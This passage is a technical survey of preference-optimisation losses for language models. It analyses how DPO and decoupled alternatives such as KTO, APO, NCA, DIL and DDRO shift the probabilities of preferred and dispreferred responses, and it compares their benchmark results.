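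How much a gate can help also depends on the amount of displacement to prevent. On Anthropic-HH, DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred responses by 6.24 nats on Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 on LLaMA-7B. With the gate, the preferred responses gained probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset. On LLaMA-7B, the second version of the gate also raised the log-probability of the dispreferred responses by 0.08 nats. Mouiche and Bahi attribute this to the overlap, because the upward push it carries from the preferred response can outweigh the weakened downward push on the dispreferred one.

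To evaluate outputs, Mouiche and Bahi asked GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 to compare answers to 30 held-out UltraFeedback prompts. They tested gated versions of DPO, IPO, Cal-DPO and DPO-Shift on two models. The gated model won more often than its ungated counterpart in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. This consistency is encouraging, but the comparisons are far from independent because they reused the same few prompts. Mouiche and Bahi list human judgments and standard benchmarks as future work.

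### Splitting the loss with a stop-gradient

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Preference Optimization*, set out to decouple the responses by replacing DPO's log-sigmoid with an absolute value. Let x_w and x_l be the changes in each response's average log-probability per token, measured from the reference model. Their first version of the loss is

L = 2β |x_w − x_l − 1/(2β)| + λ max(0, −x_w)

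The second term penalizes a fall in the preferred response below its reference level. The absolute value alone does not decouple anything, because it still depends only on x_w − x_l. Below the target difference of 1/(2β), the incentives are

d_w = 2β/|y_w| and d_l = 2β/|y_l|

where |y_w| and |y_l| are the lengths in tokens. For responses of equal length, the ratio is exactly 1, as in DPO. Above the target both incentives change sign and the ratio is still 1. What the absolute value does change is the strength of the push, which no longer fades as the responses separate.

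The argument for the change also contains an error. Wang, Sun and colleagues define their variables as logarithms of probability ratios but use the derivatives that Feng and colleagues obtained for the ratios themselves. This mismatch makes DPO look unbalanced.

The separation comes from the next step, which makes two copies of the loss and applies a stop-gradient to one response in each:

L_w = r₁ × 2β |x_w − sg(x_l) − 1/(2β)| + λ max(0, −x_w)

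L_l = r₂ × 2β |sg(x_w) − x_l − 1/(2β)|

L = 2/(r₁ + r₂) × (r₁ L_w + r₂ L_l)

Here r₁ and r₂ are fixed coefficients, not rewards. Only L_w now directly affects the preferred response, and only L_l directly affects the dispreferred one. The published formulas apply each coefficient twice, so the ratio of the two gradients is (r₁/r₂)² when the responses have equal length and the penalty is off. Splitting the loss controls the relative size of the gradients, but both still reverse at the same point because both terms depend on the same difference.

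Wang, Sun and colleagues set r₁ to 1 and β to 0.2. The target is then 2.5 nats per token, or 250 nats for two responses of 100 tokens, which training would rarely reach. For general tasks they set r₂ to 2, which gives a ratio of 0.25 and pushes harder on the dispreferred response than DPO does, so the penalty has to protect the preferred response. Its weight appears to be 10, which would raise the ratio to 6.5 whenever the preferred response is below its reference level. In the running example, the preferred response would therefore stay near that level, as it does under DPO-Positive. For mathematics they set r₂ to 0.2, which gives a ratio of 25, so training is mostly fine-tuning on the preferred solutions.

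In their runs, raising r₂ from 0.1 to 1 made the dispreferred responses fall faster and the preferred ones rise more slowly, as the formulas predict. But the dispreferred responses fell even when r₂ was 0.1, whereas such a high ratio would have raised them if the overlap had been as large as in the running example. The two responses' gradients were therefore probably much less aligned in these data, which would also have made the responses easier to separate.

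The table compares the results with those of DPO and of the supervised fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model from which both methods started. Infinity-Preference is a published set of preference pairs. In the second set, the preferred responses come from an instruction dataset and the dispreferred ones come from the fine-tuned model.

| Benchmark | Training pairs | Fine-tuned model | DPO | Linear Preference Optimization |
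|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Infinity-Preference | 7.65 | 8.20 | 8.16 |
| AlignBench | Infinity-Preference | 6.14 | 6.34 | 6.36 |
| MT-Bench | dataset answers over model's own | 7.65 | 7.63 | 8.02 |
| AlignBench | dataset answers over model's own | 6.14 | 5.85 | 6.05 |
| GSM8K | mathematics solutions | 84.15 | 82.34 | 88.86 |

On Infinity-Preference, the two methods are practically tied. On the second set, Linear Preference Optimization beat DPO on both benchmarks, although it fell slightly below the starting model on AlignBench. The 6.5-point difference on GSM8K is too large to attribute to sampling error. DPO did best after one epoch and then dropped quickly, while Linear Preference Optimization improved for three epochs. This fits the view that the preferred response should not lose probability when it is a correct worked solution. But the comparison has no run that only fine-tunes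 on those solutions, so it is unclear whether the dispreferred responses contributed anything.

A speech recognition test suggests that the exact balance may matter little. Raising r₂ from 1 to 2 and then 3 lowers the ratio from 1 to about 0.11 while the penalty is off, but error rates on Mandarin recordings stayed between 3.57% and 3.69% across the three settings, compared with 3.87% before preference training. The test did not include a DPO run for comparison.

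### Balancing probabilities rather than gradients

AdaDPO aims to equalise the loss's derivatives with respect to the two probabilities, so there is no reason for its incentive ratio to lie inside the band. In the practical version by Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, the ratio is

d_w/d_l = min(2, exp(x_w − x_l))

with x_w and x_l as above. This formula changes the balance only slightly unless the responses are far apart. If the preferred response has lost 12 nats and the dispreferred one 26, and both have 100 tokens, the ratio is 1.15. For a pair that the policy has moved in the wrong direction, the ratio is below 1, so the preferred response gets less weight just when it has fallen behind.

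Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 16 combinations of learning rate and β for each method, which makes their comparison more thorough than most. On AlpacaEval 2, AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of the 16 combinations, but the higher raw win rate in only 9. The best scores for each method were:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
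|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.4% | 44.5% | 42.9% | 8.01 |
| AdaDPO | 48.3% | 46.1% | 41.5% | 8.03 |

The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard overlap and the gap on MT-Bench is negligible, so AdaDPO's advantage is limited to one other benchmark. The advantage there is clearest after correcting for length, and AdaDPO's answers were also slightly shorter on average. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues call the experiments preliminary in their ICML 2026 abstract.

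These gains can't be attributed to better likelihoods, because the training measurements cover only the loss, the margin and how often the model ranks pairs correctly. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether AdaDPO reduces likelihood displacement. Another version of AdaDPO, which balances the probabilities themselves instead of their ratios to the reference model, performed almost identically on AlpacaEval 2.

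### Selecting which tokens to contrast

All of these methods only reweight the response gradients. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues' second proposal, Sparse Preference Optimization, changes the gradients themselves. In their sentiment experiment, the gradient overlap came from text the two responses shared, so a loss that compared only the differing words would have little or no overlap to correct.

To find such words automatically, they propose learning a score u for every token and including a token in the margin only if its score exceeds a cutoff. A penalty on the number of included tokens keeps the selection small. Replacing the yes-or-no choice with a steep sigmoid lets gradient descent adjust the scores. However, the same loss would train both the scores and the model, so the selection could favour tokens that are easy to separate over those that make one answer better. The probability of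 shared text can also change even when that text is left out of the loss, because training on the other tokens changes parameters the model also uses to produce it.

TI-DPO is a partial test of this idea, since it gives important tokens more weight without removing the rest. Its incentive ratio is 1, so any separation has to come from the change in the gradients. That change was not enough when Chen, Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B. The ratio often fell below the band, and the preferred responses lost probability along with the dispreferred ones for long stretches of training. TI-DPO's average score was 27.13, barely above DPO's 26.91, and rose to 28.44 once they added reward calibration.

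## What do losses that score each response on its own optimise?

A loss that scores each response separately needs a target for each score, and preference pairs don't supply one. DPO doesn't need one, because subtracting one implicit reward from the other cancels a constant that depends only on the prompt. Decoupled losses replace this constant with something else, such as a running average, a fixed zero or a different training goal. Some provably reach their goal, but under assumptions that real datasets often violate. Decoupled losses remove the weight that the two responses share in DPO, but the responses' gradients still overlap. Most of these losses also initially update the model in exactly the same direction as DPO.

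### The constant that no longer cancels

Under the RLHF objective, the best policy satisfies a simple equation, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give as another way to interpret the implicit reward:

implicit reward = true reward − β log Z(x)

The constant β log Z(x) lies between the average and the highest true reward of the reference model's responses, so it is high for prompts that the reference model can already answer well. Suppose it is 4 for some prompt, and the two responses in a pair have true rewards of 3 and 2. Their ideal implicit rewards are then −1 and −2. The margin is still 1, but both responses should become less likely, because the model can give better ones.

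A loss that wants the preferred response above zero pushes against this optimum. With β = 0.1, the sigmoid-based decoupled loss from earlier, −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), has incentives of 0.073 to raise the preferred response and 0.012 to lower the dispreferred one at that point. The same pair of true rewards calls for different targets on other prompts:

| β log Z(x) | Ideal implicit rewards | What should happen |
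|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 and −2 | both fall |
| 2.5 | +0.5 and −0.5 | preferred rises, dispreferred falls |
| 1 | +2 and +1 | both rise |

A target of "above zero for one, below zero for the other" fits only the middle row.

Fixed clip thresholds have the same weakness. The dual-clip loss stops pushing implicit rewards past 20 and −10, which correspond to true rewards of 24 and −6 when β log Z(x) is 4, and of 21 and −9 when it is 1. Thresholds closer to zero would still suit only some prompts. For a threshold to correspond to the same true reward on every prompt, it would have to change with β log Z(x), which nobody can compute for a real model.

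Decoupled losses also have an advantage, because they can use a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. Such a label contains some information about the response's absolute quality, which a comparison lacks. This advantage disappears when developers create the labels by splitting preference pairs, because the worse of two good responses then counts as bad.

### KTO's reference point

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe many preference losses as comparing a response's implicit reward with a reference point, which is the expected reward of some other set of responses. In DPO, the reference point is the reward of the dispreferred response. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the β log Z(x) term cancels. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) instead compares each response's reward with the expected reward over all the responses the policy might have written.

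The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. Their original value function contains an exponent that makes training numerically unstable, so KTO replaces it with a sigmoid. For one preferred and one dispreferred response, the loss is, up to a constant,

L = −λ_D σ(r_w − k) − λ_U σ(k − r_l), with k = β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

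The constants λ_D and λ_U set the weights of desirable and undesirable examples. Training treats k as fixed when it computes gradients, so the incentives are

d_w = λ_D β σ′(r_w − k) and d_l = λ_U β σ′(r_l − k)

where σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). This function peaks at 0.25 when u is zero and fades in both directions.

If k were exact for each prompt, it would solve the problem of the missing constant. For the best policy, β KL equals the policy's average true reward minus β log Z(x). Subtracting β KL from the implicit reward cancels Z(x) and leaves the response's true reward minus that average. In practice, as *SLIME* notes, implementations estimate the KL from mismatched outputs within a training batch, which are responses paired with prompts they do not answer. They use one estimate for the whole batch, so it cannot reflect differences between prompts.

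The reference point affects how strongly KTO pushes a response up or down, but not which way. If λ_D and λ_U are equal, KTO raises any response that is labelled desirable more than half the time and lowers any other, without a finite target, so it does not recover the RLHF policy even with perfect data. Because σ′ approaches zero in both directions, KTO also pushes only weakly on a preferred response that has fallen far below the reference point. At r_w − k = −5, the incentive to raise the response is 0.0066β, compared with 0.993β under the sigmoid-based decoupled loss. This protects the model from mislabelled examples but weakens its defence against likelihood displacement.

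### Shifting the zero point

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives a decoupled loss directly from DPO. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) trains the implicit reward to distinguish good responses from bad ones, with a shift δ:

L = −log σ(r_w − δ) − log σ(δ − r_l)

Writing out the two logarithms shows how this relates to DPO:

L = log(1 + exp(−(r_w − r_l)) + exp(−(r_w − δ)) + exp(r_l − δ))

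Without the last two exponentials, this would be the DPO loss. They are always positive, so BCO's loss is an upper bound on DPO's for any δ. The bound is tightest when δ is the midpoint between the two rewards. (Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, print the second term as −log σ(−r_l − δ), which would demand a minimum distance from zero on each side instead of moving the zero point.)

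Using the midpoint of each pair's rewards as the shift would cancel β log Z(x), but it would also turn the loss into −2 log σ((r_w − r_l)/2), which depends only on the margin and so couples the two responses again. BCO is meant for unpaired data, where no such midpoint exists, so its shift is the average of the mean reward for thumbs-up responses and the mean reward for thumbs-down responses, tracked as a moving average.

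A dataset-wide shift corrects the overall reward level but not the differences between prompts. Suppose the ideal rewards for the preferred and dispreferred responses are −1 and −2 on one prompt and +2 and +1 on another. The preferred responses average 0.5 and the dispreferred ones −0.5, so the shift δ is zero. With β = 0.1, BCO's incentives at this ideal point are 0.073 for the preferred response and 0.012 for the dispreferred one on the first prompt, and the reverse on the second, so it moves both prompts' reward levels towards the middle.

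Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed in 2024, asks the developer to judge the level instead. It has two main versions:

APO-Zero: L = −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)

APO-Down: L = σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

APO-Zero is for data whose preferred responses are better than what the model would write, for instance because a stronger model wrote them. It has KTO's incentives with the reference point fixed at zero, so it raises one response and lowers the other. APO-Down is for data in which the model is already better than both responses. Its incentives are

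d_w = β(σ′(r_w − r_l) − σ′(r_w)) and d_l = β σ′(r_w − r_l)

At the start of training, d_w is zero and d_l is β/4, so the loss only pushes the dispreferred response down. As the margin grows, d_w turns negative and the loss lowers the preferred response too, unless that response has already fallen by more than the margin. APO-Down therefore covers the case in the first row of the table above, where both responses should fall, but its loss includes a term that depends on the margin, so it is only partly decoupled. Following the rule means guessing once for the whole dataset whether β log Z(x) lies above or below the preferred response's true reward, although the answer may vary from prompt to prompt.

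### Noise-contrastive alignment

Noise-contrastive estimation fits a distribution by training a classifier to tell its samples from samples of a known "noise" distribution. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) applies the idea to preference data. It attributes the fall in likelihood under DPO to the fact that DPO adjusts only relative rewards, and proposes noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) to learn absolute ones. For a pair, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss as

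L = −log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l)

The preferred response appears twice, once as a sample from the target and once as noise. The incentives are

d_w = β(1 − 1.5 σ(r_w)) and d_l = 0.5 β σ(r_l)

The loss pushes the preferred response up until r_w reaches log 2, about 0.69, and pushes it down above that point. This threshold corresponds to 6.9 nats at β = 0.1, or 69 nats at the guide's example setting of 0.01. The first term seems to be what prevents both likelihoods from collapsing, because it pushes the preferred response back up when r_w falls, while the penalties on high rewards fade. The guide instead attributes this protection to those penalties.

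To see what NCA puts in place of Z(x), return to the pair with true rewards 3 and 2 and β log Z(x) = 4. Assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the better response wins 73% of comparisons, and that each loss can set the two implicit rewards freely. Averaging over both possible labels gives the rewards at which each loss settles:

| Loss | Response with true reward 3 | Response with true reward 2 | Margin |
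|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| DPO | not determined | not determined | 1 |
| Sigmoid-based decoupled loss | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| BCO with shift δ | δ + 1 | δ − 1 | 2 |
| NCA | +0.38 | −0.62 | 1 |
| Dual-clip loss | +20 | −10 | 30 |
| KTO with equal weights, APO-Zero | rises without limit | falls without limit | grows without limit |

The sigmoid-based loss fits each reward to the log-odds that the response wins, which doubles the margin. NCA gets the margin right, and each of its rewards is the true one minus 2.62. With rewards measured in units of β, this is the value β log Z(x) would have if these two responses were the only ones and the reference model gave each a probability of one half. NCA thus estimates β log Z(x) from the pair alone. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* proves that the method converges to the optimal policy under ideal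 conditions, but two responses give a very rough estimate of an average over all possible responses.

### Imitating the preferred responses

Another way to handle the normalising constant is to train the policy to match the distribution of preferred responses, π_chosen, instead of maximising a reward. The ideal probability ratio for a response is then π_chosen/π_ref. Multiplying it by π_ref gives π_chosen, which sums to 1 by definition, so the normalising constant is 1 for every prompt. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used this to build Direct Imitation Learning (DIL) in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*. DIL does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, so it can also describe circular preferences, in which A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A.

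DIL estimates the ratio with standard statistical losses. With q_w and q_l for the ratios π_θ/π_ref of the two responses, its three versions are

LSIF: L = −q_w + ½ q_l²

BCE: L = log(1 + 1/q_w) + log(1 + q_l)

UKL: L = −log q_w + q_l

The BCE version is the sigmoid-based decoupled loss with β = 1.

Estimating π_chosen/π_ref requires samples from both distributions. Xiao and colleagues note that both the preferred and dispreferred responses could serve as samples from the reference model, but they use only the dispreferred ones because the aim is to make those less likely. As a result, all three losses settle at the ratio of preferred to dispreferred responses, and the constant reappears.

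The earlier example with three possible responses shows the effect. The responses have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and −1, respectively. The reference model generates pairs of responses, and the Bradley–Terry model labels which response in each pair is preferred.

| Quantity | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum with β = 1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
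| Share of preferred responses | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Share of dispreferred responses | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| DIL's target probabilities | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

DIL's targets add up to 1.20, so no policy can reach them all. The table also qualifies Xiao and colleagues' claim that RLHF is a form of imitating the preferred responses. Their derivation replaces the reference model with a distribution that gives each of the two responses in the pair probability one half. In the table, the RLHF optimum favours the best response more strongly than the preferred data do. Matching the preferred data is equivalent to sampling two responses from the reference model and keeping the one that wins.

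Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO), by Higuchi and Suzuki, uses the dispreferred responses more carefully. It assumes that the reference model is a fixed mixture of the two kinds of response:

π_ref = t × π_chosen + (1 − t) × π_rejected

Here π_rejected is the distribution of dispreferred responses. Any policy then implies a distribution of dispreferred responses, obtained by subtracting the policy's share from π_ref, and DDRO fits both distributions to the data. With t = ½ its loss is

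L = −log q_w − log(2 − q_l) + constant

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the method is statistically consistent, meaning that the policy converges to π_chosen with enough data and a flexible enough model, whatever the structure of people's preferences.

For pairs sampled from the reference model, the mixture assumption holds exactly with t = ½, since each pair contributes one response of each kind. With separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, it holds only if the model's approval rate is the same on every prompt. The assumption fails when other models or people wrote the responses. The proven error bound is also too loose to be useful for long responses, because it contains the factor 1/m², where m is the probability of the least likely preferred response. If that response has a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.5, the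 factor is about 10⁶⁰.

The loss is also unstable. Its incentives are 1 for the preferred response and q_l/(2 − q_l) for the dispreferred one. The second grows without limit as q_l approaches 2, which takes a rise of only 0.69 nats in the whole response's log-probability. Higuchi and Suzuki saw spikes in the gradient and applied a log-sigmoid to each example's loss to suppress them. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out that this fix removes the consistency guarantee. For t = ½, one can work out that if a response's true ratio π_chosen/π_ref is a, the modified loss gives it a target of 3a − 2. The best response in the example, with a ratio of 1.29, gets a target of 1.87, and any response with a ratio below two-thirds gets a target of zero.

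Takahashi and colleagues avoid the fix by estimating π_chosen/π_ref directly. Under the mixture assumption this ratio cannot exceed 1/α, where α is their symbol for t. Their Relative Density Ratio Optimization (RDRO) has the loss

L = (1 + α) log(1 + q_w) − log q_w + (1 − α) log(1 + q_l)

The push on the preferred response stops at q_w = 1/α, and the push on the dispreferred one fades to zero as q_l falls. Both stay bounded, and convergence to π_chosen is still guaranteed. With α = ½, the loss is exactly NCA's loss for a pair with β = 1, although the two are derived differently. The consistency bound for this loss has much smaller constants than DDRO's. But it limits the squared error in the probabilities of whole responses, and for long responses that error is tiny even if the policy's probabilities are wrong by a large factor.

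The incentives of these losses differ most when the preferred response has lost probability:

| Loss | d_w | d_l | Both at the start | d_w after a fall of 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIL, LSIF | q_w | q_l² | 1 | 0.007 |
| DIL, BCE | 1/(1 + q_w) | q_l/(1 + q_l) | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| DIL, UKL | 1 | q_l | 1 | 1 |
| DDRO, original | 1 | q_l/(2 − q_l) | 1 | 1 |
| DDRO, modified | q_w/(q_w + 2) | q_l/(4 − q_l) | 0.33 | 0.003 |
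| RDRO, α = ½ | (2 − q_w)/(2 + 2q_w) | q_l/(2 + 2q_l) | 0.25 | 0.990 |

LSIF (the default in DIL) and the modified DDRO almost stop pushing up the probability of a preferred response once it has become unlikely. The original DDRO, whose incentives Chen, Wu and colleagues list, keeps pushing it up. An analysis of the published formula can therefore mislead readers about the loss that developers actually train with.

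### Is Bregman preference optimization decoupled?

Sources disagree about one further density-ratio method. Chen, Wu and colleagues name Bregman preference optimization (BPO) alongside DIL and DDRO as a method that separates the two responses. Its own formula shows that it does not. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, define one ratio for the whole pair:

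R = exp(−(r_w − r_l))

L = h′(R) R − h(R) − h′(1/R)

The function h can be any smooth, strictly convex function, and one choice gives DPO. The loss depends on the two responses only through R, and hence only through the margin, so it is coupled. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) extends the method to data with safety labels and derives its gradient as a single positive weight times s_w − s_l, so the incentive ratio is always 1. A safety label changes the weight but not the gradient's direction.

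DIL and DDRO estimate a ratio for each response, while BPO estimates one for each pair. The three methods are easy to confuse because they all measure the error in a ratio with Bregman divergences, a family of distance measures, and share names such as LSIF. Since β log Z(x) cancels in R, BPO keeps DPO's guarantee. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough model capacity, every valid h leads to the same optimal policy as DPO.

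The choice of h changes how training reaches the optimum. At a margin of zero, DPO's weight is 0.5β and LSIF's is 4β. At a margin of 2, DPO's falls to 0.12β, while LSIF's rises to about 15β. If every pair has only one label, nothing balances this growing weight, so the guarantee depends on pairs sometimes receiving the opposite label.

### Learning from only one kind of feedback

With separate terms, a model can be trained on good or bad examples alone. Training on good examples alone is supervised fine-tuning, which slows by itself because the gradient on a token's logit has magnitude 1 − p and shrinks as the token's probability p approaches 1.

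Training on bad examples alone has the opposite effect. A log-probability can fall without limit, and 1 − p grows as the bad token's probability p falls. With two possible tokens and a step size of 1, each step lowers the bad token's logit relative to the other's by 2(1 − p), which is 0.2 when p is 0.9, 1 when p is 0.5 and 1.98 when p is 0.01. The steps approach their maximum size of 2 and continue for as long as training does, and they also affect other text because the model's parameters are shared.

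A weight that fades can slow this down. Negative preference optimization, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 for unlearning (making a model forget particular text), uses

L = −(2/β) log σ(−r_l), with d_l = 2σ(r_l)

This is the dispreferred half of the sigmoid-based decoupled loss, rescaled so that the push starts at 1. For β = 0.1:

| Fall in log-probability (nats) | d_l, bare negative term | d_l, negative preference optimization |
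|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.00009 |

The loss still has no finite minimum. But if the norm of the response gradient stays constant, the log-probability eventually falls in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so taking ten times as many steps lowers it by only about 23 more nats. With the bare term, the fall is proportional to the number of steps.

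Abdolmaleki and colleagues took a different route in 2024, with a method that can learn from either kind of feedback or both. It maximises

α × average log π(preferred) − (1 − α) × average log π(dispreferred) − c × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Here α sets the balance between good and bad examples, from only bad at 0 to only good at 1, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The negative term has a constant weight, so only the penalty keeps it stable. Because this KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses, the penalty acts like fine-tuning on text that the reference model would generate.

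The example with three responses shows how strong the penalty has to be. With α = 0, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

c × π_ref(y) − π_rejected(y)

provided that this is positive for every response. With c = 2 the values are 0.65, 0.26 and 0.10, which is exactly the distribution of preferred responses. Bad examples alone are therefore enough to recover it, because the reference model is half preferred and half dispreferred in this example. With c = 1, the values for the second and third responses are negative, and the objective improves without limit as their probabilities go to zero. The required strength depends on the largest ratio of π_rejected to π_ref. That ratio can be enormous for responses that other models wrote, so the method is safest on the model's own outputs.

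### The overlap remains

Scoring each response on its own changes d_w and d_l but not the response gradients. When the gradients' overlap is positive, pushing down the dispreferred response's probability also pushes down the preferred one's. With equal weights and no initial shift, KTO, BCO, APO-Zero, NCA and all the density-ratio losses above have an incentive ratio of 1 at the start of training. Their first step on a pair therefore has the same direction as DPO's, and it lowers the preferred response's probability if DPO's would.

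After that, they differ. In the running example, where |s_w|² is 4, |s_l|² is 9 and the overlap is 5, the UKL version of DIL first lowers both responses. Its ratio is 1/q_l, which rises as the dispreferred response becomes less likely. When that response has lost 0.22 nats, the ratio reaches 1.25 and the preferred response starts to rise. At 0.59 nats the ratio is 1.8, the dispreferred response stops falling, and only the preferred one keeps changing.

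However, the dispreferred response has become only 44% less likely. To suppress it further, the loss would have to hold its ratio down for longer, and the preferred response would then lose more probability before recovering. This is consistent with the training curves that Xiao and colleagues report for Mistral-7B, in which the likelihood of the preferred responses fell less under DIL than under DPO or SimPO, but still fell.

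Splitting pairs into unpaired examples does not remove the effect either. When a dispreferred answer to one prompt shares phrasing with a preferred answer to another, lowering the probability of the first also lowers the probability of the second, even if the two never appear in the same term of the loss.

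## Do coupled or decoupled losses train better models?

In the most thorough comparison so far, well-tuned coupled losses scored higher than decoupled ones on tasks of medium difficulty, and the two types scored about the same on the easiest and hardest tasks. No loss was reliably better than DPO. But most of the decoupled losses worked best at settings where they push the two responses almost equally hard, so the comparison is weak evidence about losses that separate the responses more strongly. Stronger separation adds imitation of the preferred response to the DPO update, which should help only if that response is better than what the model would already write. Three recent open models, Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE, were all trained with DPO.

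### One pipeline for eight losses

New losses are hard to compare because their developers use different models, data and amounts of tuning. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues removed most of these differences in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (ICML 2026). They put every model through SFT, then trained it on a fixed set of preference pairs with one of eight losses. Four were pairwise (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and four were pointwise (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT).

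ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) and ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) make a useful matched pair, because they compute the same score for each response. Let p be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and let o = log(p/(1 − p)) be its log-odds. The two losses are then

ORPO: L = −log σ(β o_w − β o_l)

ASFT: L = −log σ(β o_w) − log σ(−β o_l)

Both methods originally had no β and included a fine-tuning term, which Gorbatovski and colleagues moved into the separate SFT stage.

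They trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraChat dialogues and then on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They also trained the 3B model on the TL;DR summaries. For mathematics, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B on about 53,000 pairs of solutions. They tried at least six values of β for each loss and, with a few exceptions, four learning rates. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

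The table gives the best result for each loss. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates, the Arena-Hard scores have confidence intervals, and the mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks with standard deviations over four random seeds.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
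| SFT only | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 (−0.5, +0.6) | 22.2 ± 0.2 | 24.0 ± 0.1 |
| DPO (pairwise) | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 (−1.9, +1.8) | 30.2 ± 0.3 | 32.8 ± 0.4 |
| IPO (pairwise) | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 (−1.6, +1.5) | 30.0 ± 0.4 | 32.3 ± 0.3 |
| SimPO (pairwise) | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 (−1.9, +1.9) | 28.9 ± 0.4 | 31.5 ± 0.1 |
| ORPO (pairwise) | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 (−2.0, +2.0) | 29.7 ± 0.1 | 32.8 ± 0.7 |
| APO-Zero (pointwise) | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 (−1.8, +1.8) | 28.4 ± 0.2 | 30.8 ± 0.1 |
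| NCA (pointwise) | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 (−1.5, +1.6) | 28.6 ± 0.3 | 30.8 ± 0.2 |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 (−1.5, +1.6) | 29.4 ± 0.4 | 31.0 ± 0.3 |
| ASFT (pointwise) | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 (−1.6, +1.5) | 29.0 ± 0.3 | 30.8 ± 0.1 |

On Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both benchmarks. The average gap on AlpacaEval 2 was 5.1 points for Llama 8B, where the standard error of a single score is about 0.8. On Llama 3B, the average gap was only 0.5 points. For TL;DR summaries, GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to the reference 90% to 93% of the time for every loss except ASFT (87%). APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, scored highest.

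There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. On Llama 8B, the pairwise–pointwise division gave the largest gap of all 70 on every measure, including MT-Bench with a different judge model, Kimi K2.5. On Llama 3B, it did so on two of four measures. The Llama experiments trained each setting only once, but one lucky run does not explain the gap on Llama 8B, because averaging each loss's three best settings also put all four pairwise losses ahead.

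The ranking within the pairwise group is much less certain. ORPO has the highest AlpacaEval 2 score on Llama 8B, but the lowest of the four when averaged over the three best settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that no tuned method improves on DPO. On Mistral 7B, though, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO 15.9%, a larger gap than that between IPO and Cal-DPO (12.7%). The choice of pairwise loss can therefore matter as much as the choice between the two types.

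Among the mathematics benchmarks, the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses on Qwen 14B was largest on MATH500, where they averaged 54.6% and 50.8%. On GSM8K, which is easier, they averaged 86.7% and 86.4%. On the AIME competition problems, models trained with either type solved only about 1% to 2%.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each of two other scores, and the pairwise version scored higher each time, by up to 2.4 points on Qwen 14B. But this test favours the pairwise versions. The pointwise losses treat zero as the boundary between good and bad responses, and both scores are always negative, so even a preferred response can never score above the boundary. Comparing ORPO with ASFT is fairer because both use log-odds, which can be positive or negative. ORPO, the pairwise loss, led by 0.6 points on Qwen 7B, 2.0 on Qwen 14B and 7.4 on Llama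 8B.

### How decoupled were the decoupled losses?

The classification of Cal-DPO as pointwise looks doubtful at first, because its loss contains the DPO term. With x_w and x_l for the changes in the two log-probabilities from the reference model, in nats, it is

L = −log σ(x_w − x_l) + (x_w − 1/(2β))² + (x_l + 1/(2β))²

The best β on Llama 8B was 0.0003, which sets the two targets at +1,667 and −1,667 nats. At the start of training, the squared terms contribute 3,333 to each incentive and the pairwise term only 0.5, so in practice the pairwise term hardly matters.

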